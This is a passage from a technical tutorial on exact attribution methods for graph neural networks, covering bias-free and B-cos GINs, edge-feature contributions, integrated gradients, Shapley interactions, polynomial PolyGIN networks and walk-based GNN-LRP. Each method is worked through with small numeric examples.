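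Böhle and colleagues remove the learned shift from all normalisation layers and stop batch normalisation from subtracting a mean, so batch normalisation only multiplies by $\gamma/\sigma$. Layers that compute the mean from the input itself can still subtract it, as in the layer normalisation example.

The network also has to be in evaluation mode when one computes explanations. In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean of the current batch, so a molecule's logit and its contributions depend partly on the other molecules in the batch.

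### What removing biases costs

Deleting the biases from a trained network changes its predictions, so one has to retrain or at least fine-tune it, as Arya and colleagues did when they converted pretrained image models.

The evidence on accuracy comes mostly from image classifiers. In 2021, Hesse and colleagues trained three standard networks on ImageNet with and without biases, and measured how often the correct class was among the five highest-scoring ones:

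| Network | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% |

Results that Böhle and colleagues published in 2023 are less reassuring. They compared B-cos networks with eleven conventional networks, both in their original form and retrained without biases. The difference between the two comparisons shows that, without biases, the conventional networks' accuracy, counting only the top prediction, fell by 0.8 to 7.3 percentage points, and by more than 2 points in five cases. The original accuracies came from a public library, so differences in training may explain part of the drop. The B-cos versions, which also have no biases, stayed within 2 points of the originals. A bias-free network can therefore be accurate, but removing the biases from an existing design and retraining it does not always preserve its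 accuracy.

Hesse and colleagues also trained a small network on medical survey data to predict whether a person would be alive ten years later. Removing the biases had almost no effect, possibly because the 118 inputs were one-hot encoded, with exactly one entry in each group set to 1 and the others to 0. Giving every entry in a group the same weight produces a constant, as with the brightness pairs, so the network doesn't need a bias. The same can happen with molecules whose atoms have one entry per element, and an atom's score may then include a constant that is the same for every element.

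The closest evidence for graphs is Groß and colleagues' comparison of B-cos and conventional models. With B-cos, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1 (compounds tested against lung cancer cells) and from 0.79 to 0.73 on MolHIV (compounds tested against HIV). It rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on MNIST-75sp. The models differ in their nonlinear units as well as their biases, so these results don't isolate the effect of removing biases. Hesse and colleagues recommend first testing the removal on one's own network, which for a GIN takes one extra training run.

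### Constants added before or after the network

The fixed constant that Böhle and colleagues add to every logit is $\log\frac{1}{C-1}$ for $C$ classes, or −2.08 for nine. If the software returns the logit after this addition, the gap is −2.08 for every graph and class, which makes the cause easy to recognise. Comparing the contributions with the logit before the addition removes this gap. The constant also cancels in a difference between two logits.

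The same training recipe divides the logits by a fixed number. If the backward pass starts from a logit before this division, the contributions add up to the final logit times that number. Dividing each contribution by the same number corrects the total.

If a network adds a learned positional encoding to a node's input features, the backward pass gives both the same weights, so the encoding's contribution can be listed separately. Omitting it leaves a gap between the sum and the prediction. Böhle and colleagues accept this gap in their vision transformers because they found that it did not make the explanations less interpretable. If positions are instead supplied as node features, the sum already includes their contributions.

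### Edge features

Bonds in a molecule have features too, such as single, double or aromatic. For such graphs, Groß and colleagues use a variant of their network called B-cos GINE, which adds an edge vector $e_{ji}$ to each neighbour's vector before summing:

$$x_i^{(k)} = \Psi^{(k)}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,x_i^{(k-1)} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \big(x_j^{(k-1)} + e_{ji}\big)\Big).$$

They write that this addition preserves dynamic linearity. That is true if edge features count as inputs along with node features, but not if only node features do. If two neighbours have the values 2 and 4 and each edge adds 1, the sum is 8, of which the nodes contribute 6 and the edges 2. Groß and colleagues list as a limitation that edge features act as additive biases and receive no contribution. Their claim that predictions split exactly into node contributions therefore holds for the B-cos GIN but not for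 the B-cos GINE, which they used for the di-halo-benzene molecules. They don't report how large the missing part was.

They leave edge contributions to future work, but the backward pass that gives the node contributions can supply them too. Let $e$ be the long vector of all edge features. Each node vector then has the form

$$x_i^{(k)} = W_i^{(k)}x + V_i^{(k)}e.$$

The matrices $V_i^{(0)}$ are zero, because no edge has entered yet. If $D_i^{(k)}$ is the matrix that the update function applies at node $i$ and $E_{ji}$ picks $e_{ji}$ out of $e$, then

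$$V_i^{(k)} = D_i^{(k)}\Big[(1+\epsilon)\,V_i^{(k-1)} + \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)} \big(V_j^{(k-1)} + E_{ji}\big)\Big].$$

One also computes the gradient with respect to the edge features, multiplies it by those features and adds up the products for each edge. If the network first converts the bond types into vectors with a linear layer, that layer must not have a bias either.

In the path example, suppose that each of the two edges adds 0.5 to every message it carries. The first layer then gives 0, 3 and 1.5, the second gives 3.5, 5.5 and 5, and the logit is 14.

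| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Node 1 | 3 |
| Node 2 | −10 |
| Node 3 | 15 |
| Edge 1–2 | 2.5 |
| Edge 2–3 | 3.5 |
| Total | 14 |

The edges contribute 6 of the 14, even though their features are small, because they add to the messages in both directions and in every layer. Their share can therefore grow with depth.

The node contributions still don't match the output after subtracting a baseline with all node features set to zero. The edges produce a logit of 7 at this baseline, and the difference from the actual logit is also 7, but the node contributions add up to 8. The mismatch arises because node 1's ReLU is open at the baseline, so the edges contribute 7 there instead of the 6 they contribute for the actual input. The node contributions therefore equal neither the logit nor its difference from the baseline, and only the backward pass gives the missing part for the actual input.

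A builder can also make the node contributions complete by having edge features multiply the messages instead of adding to them. For example, edge factors of 1.5 and 1.25 turn the neighbours' values 2 and 4 into 3 and 5, which add up to 8. The edges get no separate contributions, because their influence is part of the weights. The builder can instead turn each bond into a node connected to its two atoms. The bond then gets a contribution like any other node, but a message needs two layers to travel from one atom to the next.

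### From contributions to a subgraph

A list of fifty numbers is hard to read, so people usually show only the most important part of the graph. Groß and colleagues describe selecting either the $m$ nodes with the largest contributions or the smallest set of nodes whose total contribution exceeds a chosen fraction of the output. The explanation then consists of the selected nodes and the edges between them.

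The fraction rule is misleading when contributions have different signs. In the path example without edge features, node 3 contributes 15 to a logit of 8, which is 188% of the output. A target of 90% selects node 3 alone, so the explanation would appear to cover nearly the whole prediction while leaving out node 2, whose contribution of −10 is larger in magnitude than the logit. If node 2 contributed −17, the logit would be 1 and node 3's share would be 1,500%. When the logit is negative, the nodes that support the output have negative contributions, so ranking from the highest down selects the nodes that oppose it first.

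A gap causes the opposite problem. In the example with the neighbours 2 and 4, the two nodes together supply only 75% of the output, so no set of nodes can reach 90%.

Measuring the positive and negative contributions separately avoids the overshoot. The positive contributions add up to 18. Node 3 supplies 83% of that, so reaching a 90% target also requires node 1. The negative contributions add up to −10, all from node 2. Alternatively, one can rank nodes by absolute value and colour them by sign. The absolute values add up to 28, and nodes 3 and 2 account for 25 of that, or 89%.

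The top-$m$ rule doesn't overshoot, but it needs a value for $m$. In their tests, Groß and colleagues set $m$ to the number of nodes in the known rationale. That number is unknown for a new molecule, and a fixed $m$ will select weak or opposing nodes if only a few support the prediction. Any subgraph is easier to judge if the caption gives the logit, the total of the selected contributions, the positive and negative totals for the nodes left out, and any gap between the logit and the sum of these totals.

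## Other exact splits of the same prediction

Contributions that add up to the logit aren't necessarily the right ones, because infinitely many sets of numbers have the same sum. In the path example, where the features are 1, −2 and 3, the dynamic weights (3, 5, 5) give contributions of 3, −10 and 15, which add up to 8. The weights (5, 6, 5) give 5, −12 and 15, which also add up to 8. Choosing between such splits requires another principle, and researchers have proposed several that give different splits for the same network.

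### How much freedom the sum leaves

The weights (5, 6, 5) are the dynamic weights plus the row (2, 1, 0). Multiplying this row by the features gives 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, so adding it doesn't change the logit. In general, if $V(x)$ is any matrix for which $V(x)\,x = 0$, then

$$\big(W(x) + V(x)\big)\,x = W(x)\,x = f(x).$$

Suppose each of a graph's $n$ nodes has at least one nonzero feature. One can choose any contributions for $n-1$ of the nodes and set the last one so that they all sum to the prediction, and some set of weights will produce those contributions. In a molecule with 30 atoms, completeness therefore leaves 29 contributions undetermined.

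The definition of dynamic linearity doesn't narrow the choice. For any function with $f(0) = 0$, and any nonzero $x$, the matrix

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\|x\|^2}$$

satisfies $W(x)\,x = f(x)$, because $x^\top x = \|x\|^2$. The function could be a network of any design, or a lookup table. For a single logit, this matrix gives each feature a share of the output proportional to the feature's square. An atom that the network ignores completely would still get credit if its features were not all zero. It would make a useless explanation, yet it meets the definition as well as the split of a B-cos network does.

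In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) recognised this problem when they proposed models of the form $f(x) = \theta(x)^\top x$. They wrote that, without further constraints, such a model is nearly as powerful as any deep network and "surely no more interpretable", so they required the weights $\theta(x)$ to change slowly with the input.

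Networks that weren't designed to have an exact linear form can also have one. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports such forms for ordinary language models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. With suitable factors held fixed in the backward pass, the resulting matrices reproduced each model's output vector with an error of about a millionth of the output's variation, while the ordinary gradient did not reproduce it. An exact linear form is therefore not evidence that a network is easy to interpret.

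### Four splits of one B-cos unit

The rules can give different splits even for a single B-cos unit. Suppose node one has the features (3, 0) and node two has (0, 4). The network adds them and passes the sum (3, 4) to a unit with $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$ and $B = 2$, which returns 1.8.

| Rule | Node one | Node two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
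| Shapley values, absent nodes set to zero | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Shares proportional to squared features | 0.648 | 1.152 | 1.8 |

Node two's contribution is zero, negative or positive depending on which of four complete splits we use, although *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". Removing node two changes the sum to (3, 0), which points exactly along $\hat{w}$, and raises the output from 1.8 to 3, so node two was lowering the output. Gradient times input and the Shapley values both give it a negative contribution, although neither number equals the change of 1.2.

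The gradient differs from the dynamic weights because it also accounts for changes in the multiplier. Let $s$ be the summed input, $\hat{s} = s/\|s\|$ its direction and $c$ its cosine with $\hat{w}$, which is positive here. The output is

$$f(s) = \|s\|\,c^B = (\hat{w}\cdot s)^B\,\|s\|^{1-B}.$$

Differentiating the two factors in turn gives

$$\nabla f = B\,c^{B-1}\,\hat{w} - (B-1)\,c^B\,\hat{s}.$$

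For $B = 2$ and $c = 0.6$, this is 1.2 × (1, 0) − 0.36 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.984, −0.288), the same weights the ordinary backward pass gave earlier. The term with $\hat{s}$ makes node two's number negative.

Subtracting the dynamic weights $c^{B-1}\hat{w}$ from the gradient leaves

$$(B-1)\,c^{B-1}\,(\hat{w} - c\,\hat{s}).$$

The vector $\hat{w} - c\,\hat{s}$ is $\hat{w}$ without its component along $s$, so its product with $s$ is zero. The difference between the two rules is therefore a row of $V(x)$, which is why both give the right total.

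This difference is $(B-1)\sin\varphi$ times as long as the dynamic weights, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the input and the weights, so it shrinks as the two align. The ratio is 80% in the example. At an angle of 10°, it would be 17% for $B = 2$ and 35% for $B = 3$. A larger $B$ encourages alignment in training, but at any given angle it increases the difference between the two rules.

If the unit were perfectly aligned, with $\hat{w} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dynamic weights, the gradient and the squared features would all give contributions of 1.8 and 3.2, and the Shapley values would be 1.76 and 3.24. The choice of rule makes little difference for one aligned unit, but a working network always contains misaligned units as well.

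### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients start at a baseline and move to the actual input in a straight line, adding up the effect of each feature along the way. With all features at zero as the baseline, the contribution of feature $i$ is

$$x_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\,d\alpha.$$

On most networks one has to approximate the integral, which took Sundararajan and colleagues between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. B-cos GINs don't need the approximation, because their integrated gradients from a zero baseline equal feature times gradient.

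Hesse and colleagues, who proved this equality, also cover functions that satisfy $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for some power $k$, which is 1 for B-cos GINs. The gradient of such a function at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times its gradient at $x$. Since the integral of $\alpha^{k-1}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/k$, integrated gradients equal feature times gradient divided by $k$. A message that multiplies two features has $k = 2$, so feature times gradient gave twice the message in the earlier example.

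The split of 2.952 and −1.152 is therefore also the integrated-gradients split of the two-node example. For a B-cos GIN, integrated gradients take one ordinary backward pass, as the dynamic weights do. Groß and colleagues ran integrated gradients only on conventional GINs, so their comparison can't show whether the dynamic weights explain a B-cos GIN better than its own gradient does. Anyone with a trained model could test this by leaving the multipliers attached.

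The shortcut works only for the zero baseline. It fails for the B-cos GINE if the edge features stay fixed, because scaling the node features alone doesn't scale the output.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend integrated gradients with axioms, which are properties that any attribution should have. Besides completeness, they require that an input get a contribution of zero if the function doesn't depend on it, and that networks computing the same function get the same contributions. They also require linearity, so the contributions for a weighted sum of two networks must be the weighted sums of the contributions for each. According to a theorem they take from the economics of cost sharing, only path methods, which add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, satisfy all of these requirements. The straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

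This still doesn't single out one answer, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge, because averaging over several routes can satisfy the same axioms. In the two-node example, adding node one first raises the output from 0 to 3, and adding node two then lowers it by 1.2. In the opposite order, node two changes nothing and node one adds 1.8. Averaging over both orders gives node one 2.4 and node two −0.6, the Shapley values in the table.

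Integrated gradients and Shapley values split the product $x_1^2x_2$ differently. When $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output is 12. Integrated gradients assign 8 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ appears twice in the product. Shapley values assign 6 to each, because the output is zero if either feature is absent. The network's function doesn't determine whether a feature that appears twice should get twice the credit.

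### Exact path integrals in polynomial networks

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, change the network so that the integral becomes exactly computable. (Aumann–Shapley is the name for integrated gradients in cost sharing.) Their network, PolyGIN, sums neighbours' vectors as GIN does but replaces each ReLU with

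$$\sigma(z) = z + \theta z^2,$$

where $\theta$ is a trained number for each unit. They also replace normalisation with multiplication by trained constants. Every logit is then a polynomial in the node features. Each block of layers contains one such activation, which at most doubles the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ blocks the degree is at most $2^L$. The derivative along the straight line has degree at most $2^L - 1$.

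Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates a polynomial exactly from its values at a few chosen points. With $m$ points, it is exact up to degree $2m - 1$, so $2^{L-1}$ points are enough. Feng and colleagues use four blocks in their experiments, so the derivative has degree at most 15 and eight points suffice. The contributions add up to the difference between the logits at the input and at the baseline, apart from rounding. The method also works with baselines other than zero. They call the combination of network and method APEX.

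For example, suppose the first of two blocks turns $x_1$ into $x_1 + x_1^2$ and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, and the second adds the results to get $z$ and returns $z + z^2$. For $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, $z$ is 9 and the output is 90. Along the straight line, $z$ equals $5\alpha + 4\alpha^2$, so the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $1 + 10\alpha + 8\alpha^2$. Its integral is about 8.67. Multiplying this by $x_2 = 3$ gives $x_2$ a contribution of 26, and the remaining 64 goes to $x_1$.

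This network is also dynamically linear, because $z + \theta z^2 = (1 + \theta z)\,z$. Holding the multipliers fixed gives $x_1$ a contribution of 60 and $x_2$ a contribution of 30, which happen to be the Shapley values too. So even a network built to make one split exact has other exact splits. Because all of these splits are exact, the argument for APEX depends on the axioms behind integrated gradients.

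The polynomial restriction cost little accuracy in the experiments, which compared networks of equal depth and nearly equal size:

| Dataset | GIN | PolyGIN |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic graph) | 97.29% | 96.43% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90% | 89.85% |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% | 84.34% |
| Graph-SST2 (sentences) | 90.95% | 90.23% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78% | 80.98% |

These are averages over ten runs. PolyGIN trained for longer on three of the datasets, including Mutagenicity, where it made 800 passes through the data instead of 100.

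Feng and colleagues then tested whether the nodes with the highest contributions mattered to the prediction. They replaced those nodes' features with features shuffled within the graph, left the edges in place, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. They also tried keeping the top nodes' features and shuffling the rest. APEX did better on both tests than GNNExplainer, the usual approximate integrated gradients and three other methods.

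However, when Feng and colleagues ran all the methods on the same trained PolyGINs, approximate integrated gradients did almost exactly as well as APEX. This is expected, since both compute the same quantity and the approximation used 50 points. The exact integral therefore doesn't explain APEX's advantage in the main comparison. Its benefit is that it needs only eight points and leaves no error in the sum. But the number of points doubles with every block, so a network with ten blocks would need 512, far more than the approximation used. The quadratic terms can also make the values inside a deep network very large. Feng and colleagues keep their networks moderately deep and say that the trained scaling doesn't guarantee stability.

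PolyGIN's guarantee does not cover networks with ReLU, batch normalisation or softmax attention. For a zero baseline, removing the biases from a ReLU GIN gives exact integrated gradients with less computation, as a theorem by Hesse and colleagues shows. PolyGIN is worth considering if the baseline has to be something else, such as an average molecule.

### Shapley values and joint terms

The Shapley value of a node is the average change in the output from adding that node, taken over all orders in which the nodes could be added. Computing it directly requires the output for every subset of nodes, and a molecule with 30 atoms has about a billion subsets. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* reduces the number of subsets needed with an algorithm called GraphSHAP-IQ.

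The algorithm begins with joint terms, known as Möbius interactions. The joint term of a group is the part of the output that appears only when all the group's members are present. In the two-node example, node one alone produces 3 and node two alone produces 0. Together they produce 1.8, so their joint term is 1.8 − 3 − 0 = −1.2. The three terms 3, 0 and −1.2 are another exact split of the output, among groups of nodes. Dividing each joint term equally among the group's members gives the Shapley values, which are 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 for node one and 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 for node two.

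Message passing makes most joint terms zero, because a node's final vector depends only on the neighbourhood within its reach. If the pooling and the output layer are linear, the logit is a sum of terms that each depend on one such neighbourhood. Any group of nodes that doesn't fit into one neighbourhood then has a joint term of exactly zero, so the algorithm needs to run the network only for subsets within neighbourhoods. For one molecule with 30 atoms, this took 7,693 runs instead of about a billion.

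The models of Groß and colleagues qualify because they apply the nonlinear readout to each node before summing, which makes the readout part of each node's own computation. A network that pools first and then applies a B-cos readout does not qualify, because the readout can combine nodes at any distance. In the GraphSHAP-IQ experiments, giving a two-layer GCN a nonlinear readout produced joint terms between distant nodes, although explanations based on single nodes and pairs stayed similar.

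The computation GraphSHAP-IQ needs grows quickly with depth and with the number of neighbours. On Mutagenicity, it needed about 100,000 times less computation than trying every subset when the network had one layer, but only about 100 times less with three layers. The B-cos GINE for molecules has four. Computing exact values is infeasible in dense graphs such as those in PATTERN, because the neighbourhood of a node with 40 neighbours has over two trillion subsets. GraphSHAP-IQ also has an approximate version, which ignores the joint terms of large groups.

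A list of node scores can't show whether an effect belongs to one node or to several nodes jointly. In the results for a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive joint term for the benzene class belonged to the six ring carbons together. Shapley values divide this term equally among the six carbons, so a reader of the node scores couldn't tell it from six separate effects.

Shapley values also depend on how an absent node is represented. The table set an absent node's features to zero, while GraphSHAP-IQ by default replaces them with the average features of the graph. In the two-node example, the average is (1.5, 2). Replacing both nodes' features with this average leaves the sum at (3, 4), so the baseline output is 1.8, the same as the prediction. The Shapley values become 1.87 and −1.87. They are still complete, since they add up to the zero difference between the prediction and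 the baseline, but they now measure how each node raises or lowers the output compared with an average node of this graph.

*DEGREE* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a method for ordinary GNNs, uses a single order instead of averaging over orders. It divides the nodes into a target group and a background and carries each group's part of the values through every layer, so that the two parts always add up to the network's own values. At a ReLU, it applies the function to the target's part first and assigns the rest of the output to the background.

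In the path example, the first ReLU at node 2 receives −2 from node 2 itself and 4 from its neighbours, and returns 2. If node 2 is the target, it gets 0 and the background gets 2. If the neighbours are the target, they get 4 and node 2 gets −2. Node 2's share therefore depends on which group is chosen as the target. The method also divides each bias between the two parts in proportion to their absolute values, so the parts still add up exactly. For parts of 6 and −2 and a bias of 1, the shares of the bias are 0.75 and 0.25. This division is a convention, since neither group supplied the bias.

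### Why choose the dynamic weights?

Groß and colleagues prefer the dynamic weights because these are the factors the layers applied to this input. They define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the computation the model actually performed, and a record of those factors seems to meet that definition. They also argue that alignment gives the contributions meaning "beyond formal exactness", because large weights should then indicate patterns the network has learnt to respond to.

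In the two-node example, the dynamic weights show which node contains the feature the unit responds to. Only node one has that feature, so it gets 1.8 and node two gets 0. For a reader who wants to see which atoms contain the pattern that triggered a prediction, this split is better than 2.952 and −1.152. But computing the multiplier of 0.6 from both nodes is as much a part of the network's computation as multiplying by it, and the dynamic weights reflect only the multiplication.

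### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must have the same contributions. They argue that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, a definition that doesn't depend on how the network is built. Their practical reason is that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and its initial weights may determine which one training finds. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* adds that without this requirement, contributions could carry information about the architecture.

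Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values pass this test because they depend only on the function. The contributions of bias-free ReLU networks nearly always pass too, since their dynamic weights are almost always the gradient, but B-cos contributions can fail.

For example, let $s = (s_1, s_2)$ be a summed vector with no negative entries and let $n$ be its length. Two B-cos units with $B = 2$ and the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) return $s_1^2/n$ and $s_2^2/n$, which add up to $n$. Network A uses these units to compute

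$$n + 2s_1 + \frac{s_1^2}{n}.$$

Network B puts $n$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ into a new vector and applies another B-cos unit with $B = 2$ and weights proportional to (1, 1, 0). After multiplication by the constant $2\sqrt{2}$, the result is

$$\frac{(n + s_1)^2}{n}.$$

Expanding the square gives network A's formula, so the two networks agree for every such input. With the nodes (3, 0) and (0, 4), both return 12.8:

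| Split | Node one | Node two |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic weights, network A | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| Dynamic weights, network B | 7.68 | 5.12 |
| Gradient times input, both networks | 10.752 | 2.048 |

These two networks give the same output for every input, but their dynamic weights split that output 3 to 1 in one network and 3 to 2 in the other.

Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that one can also consider attribution methods that depend on the implementation. Someone debugging a network may want to know that A and B compute the same result in different ways. A chemist who wants to know which atoms make a compound active has no use for the difference, because both networks would predict the same activity for every compound. For the chemist, contributions that vary between equivalent networks partly reflect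 something other than chemistry.

Trained networks are rarely exactly equivalent, but a builder can look for the same problem by training several copies from different starting values. If the copies make nearly the same predictions on real and altered graphs but the nodes' contributions differ a lot between copies, it would be unwise to draw conclusions about the subject matter from a single copy.

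### Do the weights behave like coefficients?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola test weights in another way. In a linear model, a coefficient both gives a feature's contribution and predicts what happens when the feature changes slightly. To keep this second meaning, they require $\theta(x)$ to be close to the gradient of $f$ and to change little between neighbouring inputs. During training they add a penalty, which for raw input features is

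$$\|\nabla f(x) - \theta(x)\|.$$

The penalty measures the difference between the gradient and the dynamic weights. Penalizing this difference more heavily makes the weights more stable but can reduce accuracy.

In the two-node example, the difference between the gradient and the dynamic weights has a length of 0.48, while the dynamic weights themselves have a length of only 0.6. Raising node two's feature from 4 to 4.1 lowers the output from 1.8 to about 1.771. The gradient predicts this fall, but the dynamic weights predict no change. A B-cos unit therefore fails the requirement when it is misaligned, though it comes close to meeting it when well aligned.

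The weights of a ReLU network without biases, by contrast, equal the gradient but can jump, as they did in the path example when a change to node 2's feature activated a ReLU. With $B = 2$, the weights of a B-cos unit change gradually as the input changes, except near zero. For $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, the multiplier is 1 for the input (0.01, 0) and 0 for the nearly identical input (0, 0.01).

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) supports the demand for stability by proving that gradient explanations are informative about a function if its gradient changes little in a region around the input. A bound on the gradient's size alone isn't enough to make them informative. An exact sum at one input is therefore weak evidence about similar inputs.

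*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) argues against judging an explanation's stability by the input alone. Because the underlying model's behaviour may itself change abruptly, the paper recommends comparing changes in the explanation with changes in that behaviour. The objection is stronger for molecules, because their features are usually zeros and ones. Replacing a carbon with an oxygen is the smallest possible change of element, but it can alter the chemistry completely, and an explanation that stayed the same would be suspicious.

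The gradient comparison is still useful for such graphs because it takes only one more backward pass. One computes the contributions once with the multipliers held fixed and once with them attached, then compares the two lists node by node. In the two-node example, they differ by 1.152 at each node, which is 64% of the output, and node two changes from neutral to opposing. If the lists agree for a real molecule, the choice between dynamic weights and integrated gradients makes no difference for that molecule. If they disagree about which atoms matter, or about their signs, the caption should name the rule that produced the colours.

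## What node contributions leave out: deletion, edges and combinations

In the three-node path, node 2 contributes −10 to a logit of 8. Subtracting that contribution gives 18, but rerunning the model gives 20 if the node's feature is set to zero and 4 if the node is deleted together with its edges. All three results are correct, and they differ because each comes from a different operation.

### Zeroing a node and deleting it

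| Question about node 2 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much of the logit came from its feature? | −10 |
| How much does the logit change if its feature becomes zero? | +12 |
| How much does the logit change if the node and its edges disappear? | −4 |

A node's contribution is an answer only to the question in the top row, because it is calculated with the multipliers that the network applied to this input. If those multipliers stayed the same after zeroing node 2, the logit would be 3 + 15 = 18. But without node 2's −2, the first sum at node 1 rises from −1 to 1, so its ReLU outputs 1 instead of 0. The second layer passes this 1 on to nodes 1 and 2, which adds 2 to the logit.

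A node with a feature of zero still collects its neighbours' numbers and passes them on. Deleting node 2 stops this too. Nodes 1 and 3 are left with no neighbours, so they keep the values 1 and 3 through both layers, and the readout adds them to get 4. The other 16 of the 20 depended on node 2, either because the signal passed through it or because the network read the signal out there.

Node contributions are useful for checking whether a prediction came from features that should not matter. Zeroing a node's features tests whether the prediction depends on them, and deleting the node tests whether it depends on the node itself. A chemist who plans to replace one atom with another usually needs neither test and should run the network on the new molecule instead.

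### Where the structure goes

Groß and colleagues write the dynamic weights as a function of both the features and the adjacency matrix, but the split has no terms for the matrix's entries. Edges therefore get no score, whether or not they have features of their own. A node's score includes only the signal that starts at that node, not the signals it passes on from others.

Yet the logit can depend heavily on the edges. Deleting only the edge between nodes 1 and 2 lowers it from 8 to 5, and deleting only the edge between nodes 2 and 3 lowers it from 8 to 3. Deleting both lowers it to 4, so the effects of the two edges aren't additive either.

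The omission matters most when all nodes have the same features and only the shape of the graph can determine the label. If every node in the path has the feature 1, every ReLU passes its input unchanged, and the contributions are the walk counts 5, 7 and 5, which add up to 17. The features carry no information about the graph, but the split assigns the whole logit to them. Deleting node 2 would leave a logit of only 2, because 15 of the 17 walks include node 2.

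The zero baseline doesn't separate structure from features either. When all node features are zero, a bias-free network without edge features returns zero whatever the graph's structure.

Supplying neighbour counts as a node feature, as in BA-2Motif, makes some of the graph's structure visible in the node contributions. The BA-2Motif task is to distinguish a ring of five nodes from a "house", which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. That edge gives two nodes an additional neighbour, so it can show up in their contributions. But the feature also makes deletion ambiguous, because the logits can differ depending on whether deleting a node also updates its neighbours' counts.

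Di-halo-benzene molecules have two halogen atoms on a ring of six carbons, and their class depends partly on whether the halogens are on adjacent carbons, separated by one carbon or opposite each other. In all three arrangements, the rationale consists of the six carbons and two halogens. A drawing of the selected atoms would show how far apart the halogens are, but none of the node scores would indicate that the network had used this distance.

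### Regrouping the same products by walk

The node totals omit information about the individual walks behind the dynamic weights. With the original features, the ReLU at node 1 blocks four walks and leaves 13. Each remaining walk carries the feature of its starting node, so three walks carry 1, five carry −2 and five carry 3. Summing these values by starting node gives the contributions 3, −10 and 15, which total 8.

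The walks can also be grouped by the edges they use. Dividing each walk's value equally between its two steps gives 2.5 to the edge between nodes 1 and 2 and 4 to the edge between nodes 2 and 3. Steps that stay at node 2 get −2, and those that stay at node 3 get 3.5. The total is again 8.

One can compute this split without listing walks, by multiplying each entry of the adjacency matrix by its gradient, with the multipliers held fixed, and dividing by the number of layers. The matrix must include each node's connection to itself. Because the matrix enters once per layer, the products would add up to the logit times the number of layers without the division.

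Lu and colleagues use a similar rule in GOAt, dividing credit equally among the variables in each product of the expansion. Leaving the multipliers aside, the walk 3–2–1 contributes 3 × 1 × 1 = 3, so node 3's feature and the two edges would get 1 each. GOAt makes a further adjustment because the multipliers also depend on features and edges. He and colleagues point out in their paper on edge gradients that each of GOAt's products is a walk through single units, so algorithms for summing walks can compute them too. Equal shares are a convention, as they were for a message that multiplies two features.

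Walks are most useful for estimating deletions. A walk remains after a deletion only if it never visits the deleted node. Deleting node 2 leaves only one of the 13 open walks, 3–3–3, which carries 3, so the estimated logit is 3, while the actual logit is 4. The table lists the estimated and actual logits for deleting each node.

| Node removed | Sum of the other contributions | Logit with its feature at zero | Sum of the remaining walks | Logit with the node deleted |
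|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 18 | 20 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | −7 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The sum of the other nodes' contributions estimates the logit after a node's features are zeroed, and the sum over the remaining walks estimates it after the node is deleted. Both estimates are exact for node 1, because removing it changes no other multiplier. Removing node 3 turns ReLUs off, so both estimates are wrong.

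### GNN-LRP

Schnake and colleagues arrived at walks by treating the adjacency matrix, rather than the node features, as the network's input. Because this matrix enters at every layer, the output contains products of edges, and analyzing one edge at a time misses their joint effects. They prove that in a network with $T$ layers, products of $T$ edges account for the whole output if the functions that update the nodes and read out the result are piecewise linear and doubling their input doubles their output.

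ReLU networks without biases meet both conditions. B-cos units aren't piecewise linear, but the walk products still add up to the logit if the multipliers are held fixed.

The simplest version of the method, GNN-GI, repeatedly multiplies edges by gradients, which gives the 13 walk values in the path example. GNN-LRP replaces the gradients with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through a network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. One of these rules gives extra weight to positive connections. For example, a ReLU unit that receives 4 and −2 returns 2. Doubling the positive part for the explanation gives 8 and −2, and rescaling these to add up to 2 gives 2.67 and −0.67. The split is still exact and the opposing terms are smaller, but the shares no longer reflect the factors that the network applied, so they differ from those given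 by the dynamic weights.

Schnake and colleagues trained a GIN to distinguish two kinds of random graph whose nodes all had the feature 1. The walks that passed through or stayed at a highly connected node contributed most to the prediction. Node scores for the same graph also highlighted important nodes, but did not show whether those nodes mattered alone or through their neighbours.

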